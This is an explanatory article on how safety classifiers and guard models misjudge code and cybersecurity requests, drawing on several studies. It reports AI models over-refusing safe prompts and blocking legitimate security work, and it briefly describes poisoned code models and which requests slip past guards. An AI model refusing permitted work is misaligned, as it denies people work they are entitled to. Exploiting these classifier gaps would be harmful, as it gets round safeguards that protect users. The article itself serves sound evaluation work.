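# How text-safety classifiers misjudge code and security work

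## What are moderation classifiers, and how are their errors counted?

A moderation classifier labels text as allowed or disallowed under a safety policy. Companies that offer large language models run these classifiers on users' requests and the models' answers, and block or reroute the requests that the classifiers flag. Security work is hard to classify because defenders and attackers often ask for the same things.

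Suppose a security analyst finds malware on a company server that comes back every time the server restarts. The analyst pastes a piece of it into an AI chat and asks, "how does this persistence mechanism work?" (Persistence means whatever lets malware survive a reboot.) *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses this question as its example of a defender's prompt and points out that an attacker would use identical language. A good answer helps the analyst clean the server, but it could also help somebody write malware that is harder to remove. A request whose answer serves both defence and attack is called a dual-use request.

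Anthropic has published the categories for the cyber classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Persistence is listed as high-risk dual use, which the company expects to block. Malware reverse engineering, or taking a malicious program apart to learn what it does, is listed as benign. The analyst's question fits both categories. Anthropic says the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier that reads only the question cannot check either, even if the analyst claims to be authorised, because an attacker could make the same claim.

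*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) singles out cyber misuse as a domain where it is particularly difficult to prevent harm without also flagging harmless traffic. The paper describes harmful cyber prompts as very similar to common defensive requests and somewhat similar to coding requests, which are even more common.

### Where a request can stop

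Several checks may stand between the analyst and an answer. They differ in what they read and in who can change them.

The oldest arrangement is a moderation endpoint, a web service that takes in a text and returns a score for each category of harm. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's endpoint as a GPT-based classifier with eleven categories, including hate and harassment. The operator of such a service sets the policy, while developers who use it choose what to do with the scores but cannot retrain the classifier. Inan and colleagues also criticized the existing services because none distinguished between judging a user's message and judging a model's answer.

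An alternative is a guard model, a separate language model trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard takes in a numbered list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories. The probability of that first word also serves as a score. Because Meta released the weights, developers can run the model privately, rewrite the category list or train the model further.

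A guard model works from text alone. The four compared in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) had no access to the internal state of the model they monitored. The text a guard receives depends on whether it is checking a prompt or an answer. According to *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Meta's guide to Llama Guard 4, developers must leave out the answer when checking a prompt, but include the prompt as context when checking an answer.

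A classifier's errors depend heavily on whether it checks prompts or answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models, compares the two on English text. Using Llama Guard 3 to check only users' prompts cut policy violations by 76% compared with the unguarded model, but raised false refusals, meaning refusals of requests that should have been answered, by 95%. Checking only the model's answers cut violations by 75% and raised false refusals by 25%. A likely reason is that suspicious questions often get harmless answers, which a guard that checks answers can let through.

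A prompted classifier is a general language model that is given a written policy and the text to judge, so it needs no special training. Kramár and colleagues did this with three Gemini models. Whoever writes the instruction can change the policy in minutes. But running a second model of comparable ability on every exchange could double the cost.

An activation probe needs far less compute. It is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal state, the numbers the model already computes while processing a request. Only the party running the model has access to those numbers. For a closed model such as Gemini, that is the provider, so customers can't inspect or adjust the probe.

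Finally, the model itself may decline certain requests, because its developer trained this behaviour into its weights. Whether it declines depends on the whole conversation, including any instructions from the business that deployed the model. Kramár and colleagues add separate monitors because they consider current training methods too fragile to serve as the only protection.

### Blocks and refusals

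A provider block and a model refusal can look alike to an analyst because neither gives an answer. In a provider block, a separate classifier stops or reroutes the request, whereas in a model refusal the model itself writes a reply declining it.

The word "refusal" causes some confusion here, because Anthropic's technical documents use it for both. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for developers, separates the outcomes by format. When a classifier intervenes, the response carries the stop reason "refusal". When the model itself declines, the developer receives standard text, in the same form as any other answer. (Requests that fail a validation check produce an error code instead.)

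Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* covers six Claude models that include such classifiers. Its sample response shows a request blocked under the policy category "cyber", with 412 input tokens and no output tokens. The server still reports success, so a company that monitors only its error rate will miss every block, as Anthropic warns developers.

Researchers can make a similar mistake. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases, such as statements of inability or references to policy. That method works for refusals that the model writes, but it misses empty responses because they contain no phrases to find. Counting stop reasons instead misses every refusal that the model wrote out in prose. Fallback also complicates the count. A developer can have a blocked request retried on another Claude model, and the user then gets an answer even though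 the chosen model gave none.

The two also need different fixes. A provider can loosen a classifier for particular customers without changing the model. Anthropic does something like this in its access programme for vetted security professionals, but its *Cyber Verification Program* still warns approved users that they may meet "some model refusals and classifier blocks" during permitted work. Loosening the classifier will not help if the model refuses because of its training. A single figure for "requests denied" does not show whether the classifier or the model was responsible.

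### What guard models learned from

Guard models were trained mostly on chat. For the original Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues took opening messages from conversations that Anthropic had collected to study harmlessness. They had a Llama model write replies, some cooperative and some refusing, and Meta's in-house red team (staff who test systems by attacking them) labelled the results. This gave 13,997 prompts and responses, three quarters for training and the rest for evaluation. About half of the prompts were safe. The others fell into six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. None was specifically for cyber misuse. The closest was criminal planning, and the guidelines' examples of it were arson, kidnapping and theft.

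Other public collections are similar. The corpus behind WildGuard, a widely used guard model, holds 48,783 prompts and 37,976 prompt-response pairs in 13 risk categories, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). *Aegis2.0* (2025) is a set of 34,248 exchanges between people and language models, sorted into 12 main hazard categories. These collections stay in use for years. *GLiGuard* (2026), for example, describes a new guard trained on WildGuard's data. Some recent guards are trained on far more data. A table in *TRACE* (2026) lists 1.19 million training samples for Qwen3Guard and 2.80 million for YuFeng-XGuard. All of Qwen3Guard's samples and some of YuFeng-XGuard's are in-house data, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much code they contain.

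Some evidence suggests that guards trained on questions and answers do worse on other kinds of text. *Reasoning Shield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six moderation tools on reasoning models' final answers and on the step-by-step reasoning that preceded them. Every tool scored lower on the reasoning. That reasoning was still mostly prose, so the result does not settle how well the tools handle a shell script, but it gives no reason to expect them to do well.

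Classifier categories began to cover cyber misuse in 2024, but only in part. Llama Guard 3, released that July, used 13 hazard categories from an industry taxonomy and added a fourteenth, Code Interpreter Abuse. A code interpreter lets a language model run the code it writes. Meta defines the new category as content that attempts to abuse such a tool, for example through denial-of-service attacks, container escapes or privilege escalation. The category covers attacks on the machine that runs the model's code, so malware meant for someone else's computer falls outside it.

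*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's report on cyber risks, explains that Meta tested whether Llama Guard 3 could detect help with cyberattacks under an existing category, Non-Violent Crimes. The Llama Guard 4 guide lists "hacking, spyware, malware" in this category alongside fraud, burglary, drug trafficking and unlicensed firearms. A score for Non-Violent Crimes is thus an average over very different things, and a guard could do well on it while missing most malware. Some later taxonomies, including one by Li and colleagues, give the subject its own category.

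Guards with different categories are also hard to compare. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) leaves several well-known guards out of its head-to-head scoring for this reason.

### Counting the errors

Each classifier verdict falls into one of four categories. The numbers in the table come from an invented example of 1,000,000 coding requests, 100 of which are malicious.

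| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious request** | True positive: 90 | False negative: 10 |
| **Legitimate request** | False positive: 9,999 | True negative: 989,901 |

The usual measures are ratios between these boxes.

- **Recall** is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- **False negative rate** is the share of harmful items that it misses, one minus recall: 10%.
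- **False positive rate** is the share of legitimate items that it flags: 9,999 of 999,900, or 1%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really are harmful: 90 of 10,089, or 0.9%.
- **F1** combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only if both are high. Here it is about 0.018.

In this example, more than 99 of every 100 alarms are wrong, even though the classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, because legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones by almost 10,000 to one. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Better recall barely helps, since precision would still be just under 1% if the classifier caught all 100 malicious requests. For half of the alarms to be right at 90% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one legitimate request in 11,000.

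On a test set of 100 malicious and 100 legitimate requests, the same classifier flags 90 of the malicious requests and 1 of the legitimate ones. Its precision is now 99% and its F1 is 0.94, though only the mix of requests has changed. Precision and F1 from a balanced benchmark are therefore poor guides to how a classifier will perform on real traffic, where attacks are presumably rare. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on the mix in this way, and anyone who can estimate the share of malicious requests can use these two rates to estimate precision.

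Published reports do not always give both recall and the false positive rate. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* reports that Prompt Guard, a small classifier that detects attempts to override a model's instructions, has a recall of 97.5% and a false positive rate of 3.9% on unfamiliar jailbreak prompts. For the Insecure Code Detector, which looks for vulnerable code in model output, it gives a precision of 96% and a recall of 79% but no false positive rate, so the two sets of figures cannot be compared directly. F1 alone can also mislead because it ignores true negatives. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Llama Guard 3's F1 as a judge of answers is moderately lower on tool use than on English text (0.825 versus 0.939), but its false positive rate is more than four times as high (17.6% versus 4.0%).

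A false positive rate depends on which legitimate items the test includes. A classifier may never flag a cooking recipe but flag the analyst's question every time. Kramár and colleagues therefore measure false positives separately on harmless traffic unrelated to security and on hard negatives, which are legitimate examples that closely resemble harmful ones. The rate on hard negatives matters more for security work, and an average over all traffic can hide it.

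Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate work. Anthropic blocks a band of mostly harmless requests out of caution, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made that band wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. Kramár and colleagues tested a system in which a probe that needs little compute handles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a prompted classifier for a second check. If the provider instead blocks on the first alarm, the 9,999 legitimate users in the example get no answer.

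## Why does a classifier trained on prose misread code?

Programmers give everyday words technical meanings, which a classifier trained on ordinary conversation often gets wrong. Training on developers' language removes much of this error. Other errors occur because the text lacks relevant facts, such as who owns the machine where a command will run, and more training data cannot supply them.

### Violent words with technical meanings

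Consider the instruction "kill the child process, and abort if the payload is empty". It sounds alarming in everyday English, but to a programmer it is routine. A process is a running program, and a child process is one that another program started. To kill it is to stop it, to abort is to give up on a task, and a payload is the data that a message carries. ("Payload" is ambiguous even within computing, because security researchers also use it for the part of an attack that does the damage.)

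A text classifier learns from labelled examples which features go with which label. If "kill" appears mostly in threats, the classifier can treat the word itself as the sign of a threat. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) calls this lexical overfitting, where a model is overly sensitive to certain words and neglects the meaning of the whole sentence.

A fixed list of forbidden words is the crudest version of the problem. In 2021, GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, had a list of 1,170 words, including "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist", according to *Banned*, a news item from New York University's engineering school. The list kept Copilot from responding to input or generating output that contained them. A program that tabulates election results could easily need a column named "liberal". Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, the computer scientist who found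 the list, described it as "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there to avoid embarrassment rather than to protect users.

### Toxicity detectors on developers' messages

The first large measurement of the problem concerned abusive messages between software developers. Open-source projects wanted to find these messages, but most available detectors were trained on general online comments. *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions* (Sarker, Turzo and Bosu, 2020) tested five detectors on 6,533 code-review comments from Android, Chromium OS and LibreOffice, in which programmers discuss each other's proposed changes, and on 4,140 messages from the Ethereum project's channel on Gitter, a chat service. For comparison, the study used 3,000 general online comments published by Jigsaw, a unit of Google.

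Two of the researchers independently labelled every developer message. They counted insults, threats, swearing, flirtation and sexual references as toxic. They agreed on about 90% of the messages and settled the rest by discussion. They labelled 20% of the code-review comments and 35% of the chat messages as toxic. Nearly all of the messages are prose about code, with only occasional snippets, so the study tests the vocabulary of programming more than code itself.

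The Perspective API is Jigsaw's web service for scoring toxicity. DPCNN and "BERT with fast.ai" are neural networks trained on Jigsaw's comments, and Hate Speech Detection was trained on tweets. Only STRUDEL was built for software developers. It combines Perspective's score with a measure of politeness, which it computes after replacing common software terms with neutral words. The table gives each tool's F1, which combines precision and recall.

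| Tool | General comments | Developer chat | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.858 | 0.753 | 0.522 |
| STRUDEL | 0.843 | 0.732 | 0.495 |
| DPCNN | 0.861 | 0.652 | 0.406 |
| BERT with fast.ai | 0.859 | 0.660 | 0.366 |
| Hate Speech Detection | 0.577 | 0.382 | 0.095 |

Every tool did worse on developer chat than on general comments, and much worse still on code review. Sarker and colleagues attribute the gap between chat and code review to chat's larger share of toxic messages and to its swearing, which the tools detect reliably. Code review is more formal, so detectors can rely less on swear words.

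Some of the drop occurs because F1 depends on the share of texts that are toxic, which was a fifth for the code-review comments and a third for the general ones. If the shares had been the same as in the general set, Perspective's F1 on code review would have been about 0.65 instead of 0.52, still far below 0.86.

The tools also made opposite kinds of errors on code review comments. Perspective caught 76% of the toxic comments, but only 40% of the comments it flagged were toxic. Of the comments DPCNN flagged, 71% were toxic, but it caught only 29% of the toxic comments, down from 83% on general text. Training on everyday prose can therefore make a classifier miss harmful material in a technical setting as well as flag harmless material.

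These figures come from a deliberately difficult sample. Fewer than 1% of developers' messages are toxic, so the researchers took every message that Perspective scored above 0.5 and added a random selection of lower-scoring ones. Perspective had flagged only about 3,200 (0.24%) of the 1.34 million code-review comments from the three projects. A developer would therefore rarely have run into a false alarm, even though most of the alarms were wrong.

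Sarker and colleagues then looked at what most of the tools got wrong. Many errors came from words with a second, technical meaning. One reviewer wrote of some unneeded code, "so let's kill them", and another asked a colleague to "remove the old, dead code". The researchers also list "execute", "die", "garbage", "dummy", "junk", "dirty", "trash", "dump", "daemon" (a program that runs in the background) and "naked" (as in "naked pointer", a C++ term for a plain memory address). Self-deprecating remarks also caused false alarms, such as "Maybe a stupid question: where's this variable defined?" Some tools flagged unfamiliar names in capital letters, such as DCHECK, which reviewers had copied from the code.

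Ignoring technical terms that sound rude would create new errors, because developers also use them as insults. "Garbage" is harmless when it describes leftover data in memory and rude when it describes a colleague's work, so a detector has to identify what the word refers to. STRUDEL, which neutralises technical terms for part of its calculation, had the lowest precision of the five detectors compared on code review (0.347). This result is not a clean test of ignoring those terms, because STRUDEL also uses Perspective's score for the original text.

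### How much did training on developers' text help?

Sarker and colleagues could retrain only two of the tools on developers' messages, and both improved. On code review, DPCNN's F1 rose from 0.406 to 0.880 and the BERT model's from 0.366 to 0.731.

In *Automated Identification of Toxic Code Reviews Using ToxiCR*, Sarker, Turzo and colleagues (2022) expanded the earlier dataset with comments from the OpenStack project, bringing it to 19,651 labelled code-review comments, 3,757 of them toxic. They tried ten learning algorithms and several ways of cleaning the text, such as deleting programming keywords like "while" and "catch". The best version of ToxiCR, built on the language model BERT, reached an F1 of 0.889, with a precision of 0.907 and a recall of 0.874. On the same comments, Perspective had an F1 of 0.55. It flagged 21% of the harmless comments, against about 2% for ToxiCR, and caught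 fewer of the toxic ones.

Most of the gain seems to come from the labelled examples. Retraining a simplified version of STRUDEL on these comments raised its F1 from 0.55 to 0.85, and ToxiCR's stronger model scored only about 0.04 higher. Deleting programming keywords raised the BERT model's F1 by 0.002, which was not statistically significant.

ToxiCR also held up on the Gitter chat messages, scoring 0.847 without having been trained on them. *The Landscape of Toxicity* (2025) describes a much larger trial, in which ToxiCR flagged about 756,000 of 101.5 million GitHub comments about proposed changes. Two raters checked a random 600 of the flagged comments and judged 532 (about 89%) to be toxic.

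Results were worse on bug reports. *Silent Is Not Actually Silent* (2025) selected 203 discussion threads that had high toxicity scores from ToxiCR, a Llama model or both. Human raters found toxic comments in only 81 of them, or 40%. The comparison with GitHub is rough, since a thread contains many comments and a single false alarm is enough to select it. Even so, a classifier that does well on one kind of developer text may not do well on another.

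Technical words remained a problem even in code review. ToxiCR wrongly flagged 373 comments in its own dataset, and technical words accounted for 40% of these errors. One was "you probably wanted 'die' here", where "die" is a command. Technical words also caused 43% of the cases where ToxiCR missed a toxic comment. For instance, "junk" appeared mostly in harmless training comments, so the model missed a comment that used the word as harsh criticism.

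The remaining errors are easier to handle if moderators can see which words triggered a flag. For example, a moderator can quickly dismiss a flag triggered only by "kill". In *ToxiSpanSE*, Sarker, Sultana and colleagues (2023) had two annotators mark the offending words in the 3,757 toxic comments, then trained a model to find them. The model's F1 was 0.88, measured over individual words and word fragments.

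ToxiCR is good evidence that domain data can correct most misread vocabulary. It is much weaker evidence about programs, because the harm a program does, unlike an insult, may not be visible in the text.

### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

Chat models made the same kind of mistake. XSTest tests for it with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("kill a Python process"). Others are figures of speech, or have a harmless target ("kill weeds in my garden") or a harmless setting, such as a video game. Röttger and colleagues also wrote 200 unsafe counterparts by changing the safe prompts as little as possible, for example to "kill a person". A model therefore can't pass both sets by refusing everything or by answering everything.

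In the 2023 tests, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. A small model from Mistral fully refused under 1%, but it also answered most of the unsafe prompts, so its low refusal rate doesn't show that it could tell safe prompts from unsafe ones.

Lexical overfitting probably explains only some of these refusals. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts with a harmless setting, even though it mostly recognised the setting. Asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it declined to help with killing "whether in a video game or in real life". Removing Meta's standing instructions to the model cut full refusals across all the safe prompts from 38% to 14%. The model's training hadn't changed, so the instructions must account for the difference.

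Current models have nearly solved XSTest. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran it and several similar collections on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. Jordan describes the older collections as close to saturated, meaning they hardly separate good models from better ones any more. AIMS's *XSTest*, an entry in a Stanford catalogue of benchmarks, contains responses from 81 models and also marks the test as saturated. Developers have had the prompts since 2023 and may have trained on similar ones.

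A good XSTest score is only mildly reassuring for security work, because every prompt is a single English sentence, with no scripts or logs. The scores also measure how models answer, not how separate classifiers behave. Jordan logged blocks by providers' classifiers separately from refusals.

### Code is more repetitive than prose

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes source code as having much stronger regularities of syntax and structure than natural language. For example, ten programmers asked for a list of the months in Python will write almost identical code, while ten people asked to describe a year will write ten different paragraphs. Yan and colleagues also show how these regularities can defeat a method designed for prose.

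An attacker can poison a model by secretly training it to write insecure code. BAIT, a detector for poisoned models, treats a continuation as planted if the model gives it in response to many unrelated prompts. This works for prose because ordinary answers vary. In code, harmless continuations such as a list of months repeat too, so BAIT raised false alarms. It also missed planted code that had the same structure each time but different file and variable names. On several code-writing models, its F1 score was close to zero.

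Yan and colleagues built a replacement that compares the structure of the generated programs, ignoring surface details, and then has a language model check the recurring structures for a known type of vulnerability. Its average F1 was about 0.98, though the defender has to specify in advance which vulnerability types to look for. Both tools audit models rather than screen users' requests, so the result is only indirect evidence about moderation classifiers. It does suggest that the problem with regularity comes from design and training, and that a method made for code can overcome it.

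### What a program does may not show in its words

Names and comments help people read a program, but the computer skips comments, and consistently renaming variables normally doesn't change what the program does. A classifier that relies on names would wrongly flag `window.destroy()`, which closes a window in Tkinter, a Python toolkit for building windows and buttons. It would also miss a function called `tidy_up()` that deletes someone's photographs.

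Sometimes no word in the code signals that it is unsafe. Yan and colleagues give an example from Flask, a toolkit for building websites in Python. A programmer can fill in a web page with `render_template()` or `jinja2.Template().render()`. Both are valid and suit the task, but the second bypasses Flask's built-in protections and can let an attacker run code in other visitors' browsers. A reader has to know how the two commands behave to recognize which one is unsafe.

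A classifier can learn facts like these from enough code, so better training data helps here too, but only up to a point. A program may fetch further instructions from another file or server when it runs, and a classifier given only the original text cannot judge those instructions. Rice's theorem (1953) also implies that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. A classifier could still be right about nearly all the programs people submit.

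### The same text can be harmless or harmful

The command `rm -r old_reports` deletes a folder and everything in it. A student may run it to clear their own old drafts off a laptop. Someone else may run exactly the same command on a company server and destroy the only copy of a colleague's records, which they may have no right to touch.

A classifier that sees only the text has to treat identical requests alike, whether or not the sender has permission to do what they describe. Suppose that 100 people send the same request, 95 of them with permission and 5 without. If the classifier passes the request, it misses all 5 harmful cases, and if it blocks the request, it stops 95 people from doing legitimate work. More training examples could improve its estimate of the 95%, but it still could not identify the 5. In general, if a share *p* of identical requests is harmful, no rule based on the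 text alone can have an error rate on them below *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller.

This differs from the video-game questions in XSTest, where the prompt includes the harmless setting and a better model can take it into account. Users can write that they own the server, but a classifier cannot verify this or the security analyst's claim to be authorised. To separate the 95 from the 5, a provider needs information from outside the prompt, such as a verified identity or a record of which machine the command will run on.

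## How do general guard models score on code and security text?

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 moderation classifiers on text from eight fields, including code generation and cybersecurity. The stronger classifiers caught most requests for help with an attack but few requests for insecure code. About half of the 19 also flagged a third or more of the harmless requests about software vulnerabilities.

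Fourteen of the 19 are guard models with publicly downloadable weights: five versions of Meta's Llama Guard, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI, and two models each from Google (ShieldGemma), NVIDIA (Aegis), IBM (Granite Guardian) and OpenSafetyLab (MD-Judge). Four are hosted services, two from OpenAI and one each from Microsoft and Amazon. The last, LLM Guard, uses GPT-4o to judge the text. All 19 date from 2023 to 2025.

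### From written policies to test questions

Kang and colleagues started from rules instead of a collection of harmful prompts. They gathered more than 150 policy documents, and used GPT-4o to extract the prohibitions, merge duplicates and sort the results into risk categories. Language models with little or no safety training then wrote examples that break each rule.

The researchers created harmless examples by having a model edit the harmful ones as lightly as possible. The model had to keep the sensitive subject but give the request a clearly protective purpose, such as awareness or defence, without adding disclaimers. For example, a request for an email that tricks employees into giving up their passwords might become a request for a sample of such an email for a staff training course. These hard negatives make up about half of the set. The researchers tested each classifier on the requests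 alone and, separately, on the requests together with a model's answer.

The code domain has 1,790 items. Of these, 1,056 concern bias, as in a program that ranks job applicants by nationality. The other 734 concern insecure code and cover 35 kinds of vulnerability from two standard industry lists, the CWE Top 25 and the OWASP Top 10.

For each insecure item, a model wrote a function with a hidden flaw, in C, C++, Python or Java, and a description from which another model could produce the same function. The description could not contain words that hint at danger, such as "unsafe", "weak" or "malicious". For example, it might ask for a function that looks up a customer by inserting the name a visitor types directly into a database command. That sounds routine, but a visitor who types part of a command instead of a name may be able to read other customers' records.

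The cyber domain is larger, with 8,189 items:

- 3,717 on attack techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods
- 2,310 on malware, from adware to worms
- 1,462 on phishing
- 398 on exploiting vulnerabilities
- 302 on misuse of a code interpreter

For the first two groups, the researchers gave a model the name and definition of an attack or a type of malware and asked it for malicious instructions that users might send. They did not tell the model to avoid alarming words. They produced the remaining groups with the general procedure, which used extracted rules and light edits.

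### Requests for insecure code

The table shows how eight of the classifiers did on insecure code.

| Classifier | Recall, request only | False positive rate, request only | Recall, with answer | False positive rate, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 30.5% | 4.9% | 56.4% | 28.3% |
| WildGuard | 11.4% | 1.1% | 13.9% | 0.0% |
| Aegis Defensive | 19.6% | 1.1% | 27.3% | 1.4% |
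| Granite Guardian 3B | 43.3% | 6.5% | 21.8% | 5.2% |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 31.3% | 27.5% | 71.1% | 60.0% |
| LLM Guard (GPT-4o) | 30.8% | 0.8% | 29.7% | 2.5% |
| OmniMod (OpenAI) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The published rates are consistent with an even split of 367 insecure and 367 safe requests. If that was the split, Llama Guard 3 8B caught about 22 of the insecure requests. Recall fell sharply from Llama Guard 2, which caught 21.8%, to Llama Guard 3 8B, then rose again with Llama Guard 4.

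When it could see the answer, Bedrock Guardrail caught more of the insecure code than any of the other 18 guard models. But it also flagged 60% of the safe code, so a flag was weak evidence that code was insecure. Its F1 of 0.62 was still the highest of the 19. On an evenly split test, a classifier that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67, because its recall is perfect and its precision is one half. None of the 19 reached that score on insecure code, with or without the answer.

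F1 also overstates the performance of the small version of Llama Guard 3, which has about a billion parameters. It flagged 45.8% of the insecure requests and 45.5% of the safe ones, which is no better than guessing. Yet its overall F1 on code was 50.0 out of 100, against 13.8 for the 8B version. Kang and colleagues cite comparisons like this one as evidence that larger guards are not always better. On code, however, the false positive rates suggest that the small model scores higher because it flags almost half of all requests, whether or not they are safe.

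The overall code scores also combine different results for biased and insecure code. WildGuard's overall F1 of 55.0 averages 88 on biased code with 20 to 24 on insecure code. Biased requests are probably easier to catch because they mention a group of people, and the guards' chat training data includes plenty of discriminatory text. Llama Guard 4 is the clearest exception, as it caught only 9.7% of the biased requests but 30.5% of the insecure ones.

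OmniMod, the newer of OpenAI's two moderation endpoints, had an overall F1 of 0.3 out of 100 on code. It caught none of the insecure requests and 0.6% of the biased ones. It scored 59.1 on the cyber domain.

### Requests about attacks

Each cell below gives recall first and the false positive rate second, for requests without answers.

| Classifier | Attack techniques | Malware | Exploiting vulnerabilities | Phishing |
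|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 63.3% / 0.1% | 71.4% / 0.4% | 52.3% / 4.5% | 68.3% / 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57.7% / 0.1% | 63.1% / 0.6% | 74.9% / 29.7% | 77.3% / 10.1% |
| WildGuard | 71.6% / 1.5% | 79.8% / 11.1% | 74.4% / 34.7% | 97.1% / 45.8% |
| Aegis Defensive | 77.3% / 1.9% | 78.4% / 2.5% | 77.4% / 33.2% | 76.1% / 12.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 81.7% / 3.5% | 83.1% / 18.9% | 91.5% / 70.4% | 97.0% / 73.6% |
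| Bedrock Guardrail | 78.1% / 7.2% | 73.8% / 6.9% | 60.8% / 28.6% | 84.7% / 32.8% |
| LLM Guard (GPT-4o) | 81.0% / 2.1% | 83.5% / 10.0% | 83.9% / 49.3% | 97.0% / 48.0% |
| OmniMod | 69.3% / 6.7% | 64.3% / 4.4% | 16.1% / 4.0% | 15.2% / 3.3% |

The table leaves out code interpreter misuse because its published figures match the phishing figures in every row, probably through a copying error. The overall cyber score averages all five groups, so it effectively counts phishing twice. The table also leaves out ShieldGemma because its smaller version, when tested on requests alone, flagged every item in four of the groups and none in the malware group, which looks more like a set-up fault than a response to the text.

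The guards did much better on attack techniques and malware than on insecure code, but they still missed many of these requests, even though the requests openly ask for help with something malicious. Llama Guard 4 missed 37% of the malware requests, and even the best classifier in the table missed about one in six.

Vulnerability requests produced a different kind of error. Granite Guardian 3B caught 91.5% of the harmful ones but also flagged 70.4% of the harmless ones, about 140 of 199 if the group splits evenly. LLM Guard flagged almost half of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged only 4.5% of them but missed nearly half of the harmful requests. Part of the reason may be that the researchers made the harmless requests by lightly editing harmful ones, which may have left the two more alike than in the first two groups.

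Some guards produced far fewer false positives when given the answer. Granite Guardian 3B's false positive rate on vulnerability requests fell from 70.4% to 0.5%, while its recall rose to 98.0%. Llama Guard 4's false positive rate fell from 29.7% to 1.0%. This fits Meta's tests of Llama Guard 3, in which checking answers caused far fewer false refusals than checking prompts. WildGuard's false positive rate, however, rose with the answer, from 34.7% to 52.3%.

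The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, points out that most open guards need the complete answer before they can classify it. Chat services usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a provider using such a guard has to either make users wait or let them read unchecked text.

The same report gives average F1 scores for several of these guards on seven collections of English chat prompts. The next table shows three of these averages beside the Poly-Guard results, all out of 100. The cyber column averages the scores from the tests with and without answers.

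| Guard model | General chat prompts | Cyber domain | Insecure-code requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.4 | 81.6 | 11 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 75.9 | 83.5 | 45 |
| WildGuard | 85.8 | 80.2 | 20 |

F1 depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items, so differences of a few points between the first two columns mean little. The drop in the last column is far too large to be explained by the mix. These guards classify prose about security about as well as ordinary chat, but they do much worse on requests for insecure code.

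### Do guards miss too much or block too much?

Kang and colleagues conclude that guard models have a "conservative bias", by which they mean that guards tend to let harmful text through to avoid false alarms. Their main example comes from social media posts, where the average precision was 0.701 and the average recall 0.479. (The word is confusing here. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls WildGuard too conservative on one dataset because it flags too much.)

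The finding fits the insecure-code requests well. For all 19 classifiers, the share of insecure requests they missed was larger than the share of safe requests they flagged. The same is true of attack techniques for every classifier except ShieldGemma.

On the vulnerability requests, however, ten of the 19 guard models flagged a larger share of the harmless requests than they missed of the harmful ones. Without the two ShieldGemma models, eight of 17 did. An average over all the fields hides this because the vulnerability group has only 398 of the set's more than 100,000 items.

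Security professionals usually complain that classifiers block legitimate work, which is the opposite of a conservative bias. Both can be true, because a programmer who asks for ordinary functions will rarely set off one of these guards, even when the function has a dangerous flaw, while a defender who asks how a known vulnerability works is asking about the subject on which the guards raise the most false alarms.

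It is harder to say how often that happens in practice, because the harmless requests in this test are deliberately difficult. Rates are much lower on easier material. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless general prompts, or 1.83%. Over half of the 1,805 prompts came from a collection designed to provoke needless refusals, of which it rejected only 2.2%.

Still, a high false positive rate on one subject matters a great deal to the people who work on it. Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests about vulnerabilities and 100 of them are malicious. At the rates in the table, Llama Guard 4 would flag 75 of the malicious requests and about 2,940 of the harmless ones, so only about one in 40 flagged requests would be malicious.

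These results don't show how often a commercial assistant blocks its users' requests, because the provider may run different classifiers and the model may refuse even when no classifier flags a request.

### Insecure code is not malicious code

Insecure code contains a flaw, usually a mistake, that an attacker could exploit, while malicious code is written to do harm. Guard models are mainly meant to stop people who want to do harm, but a programmer who gets an insecure database query is normally a victim.

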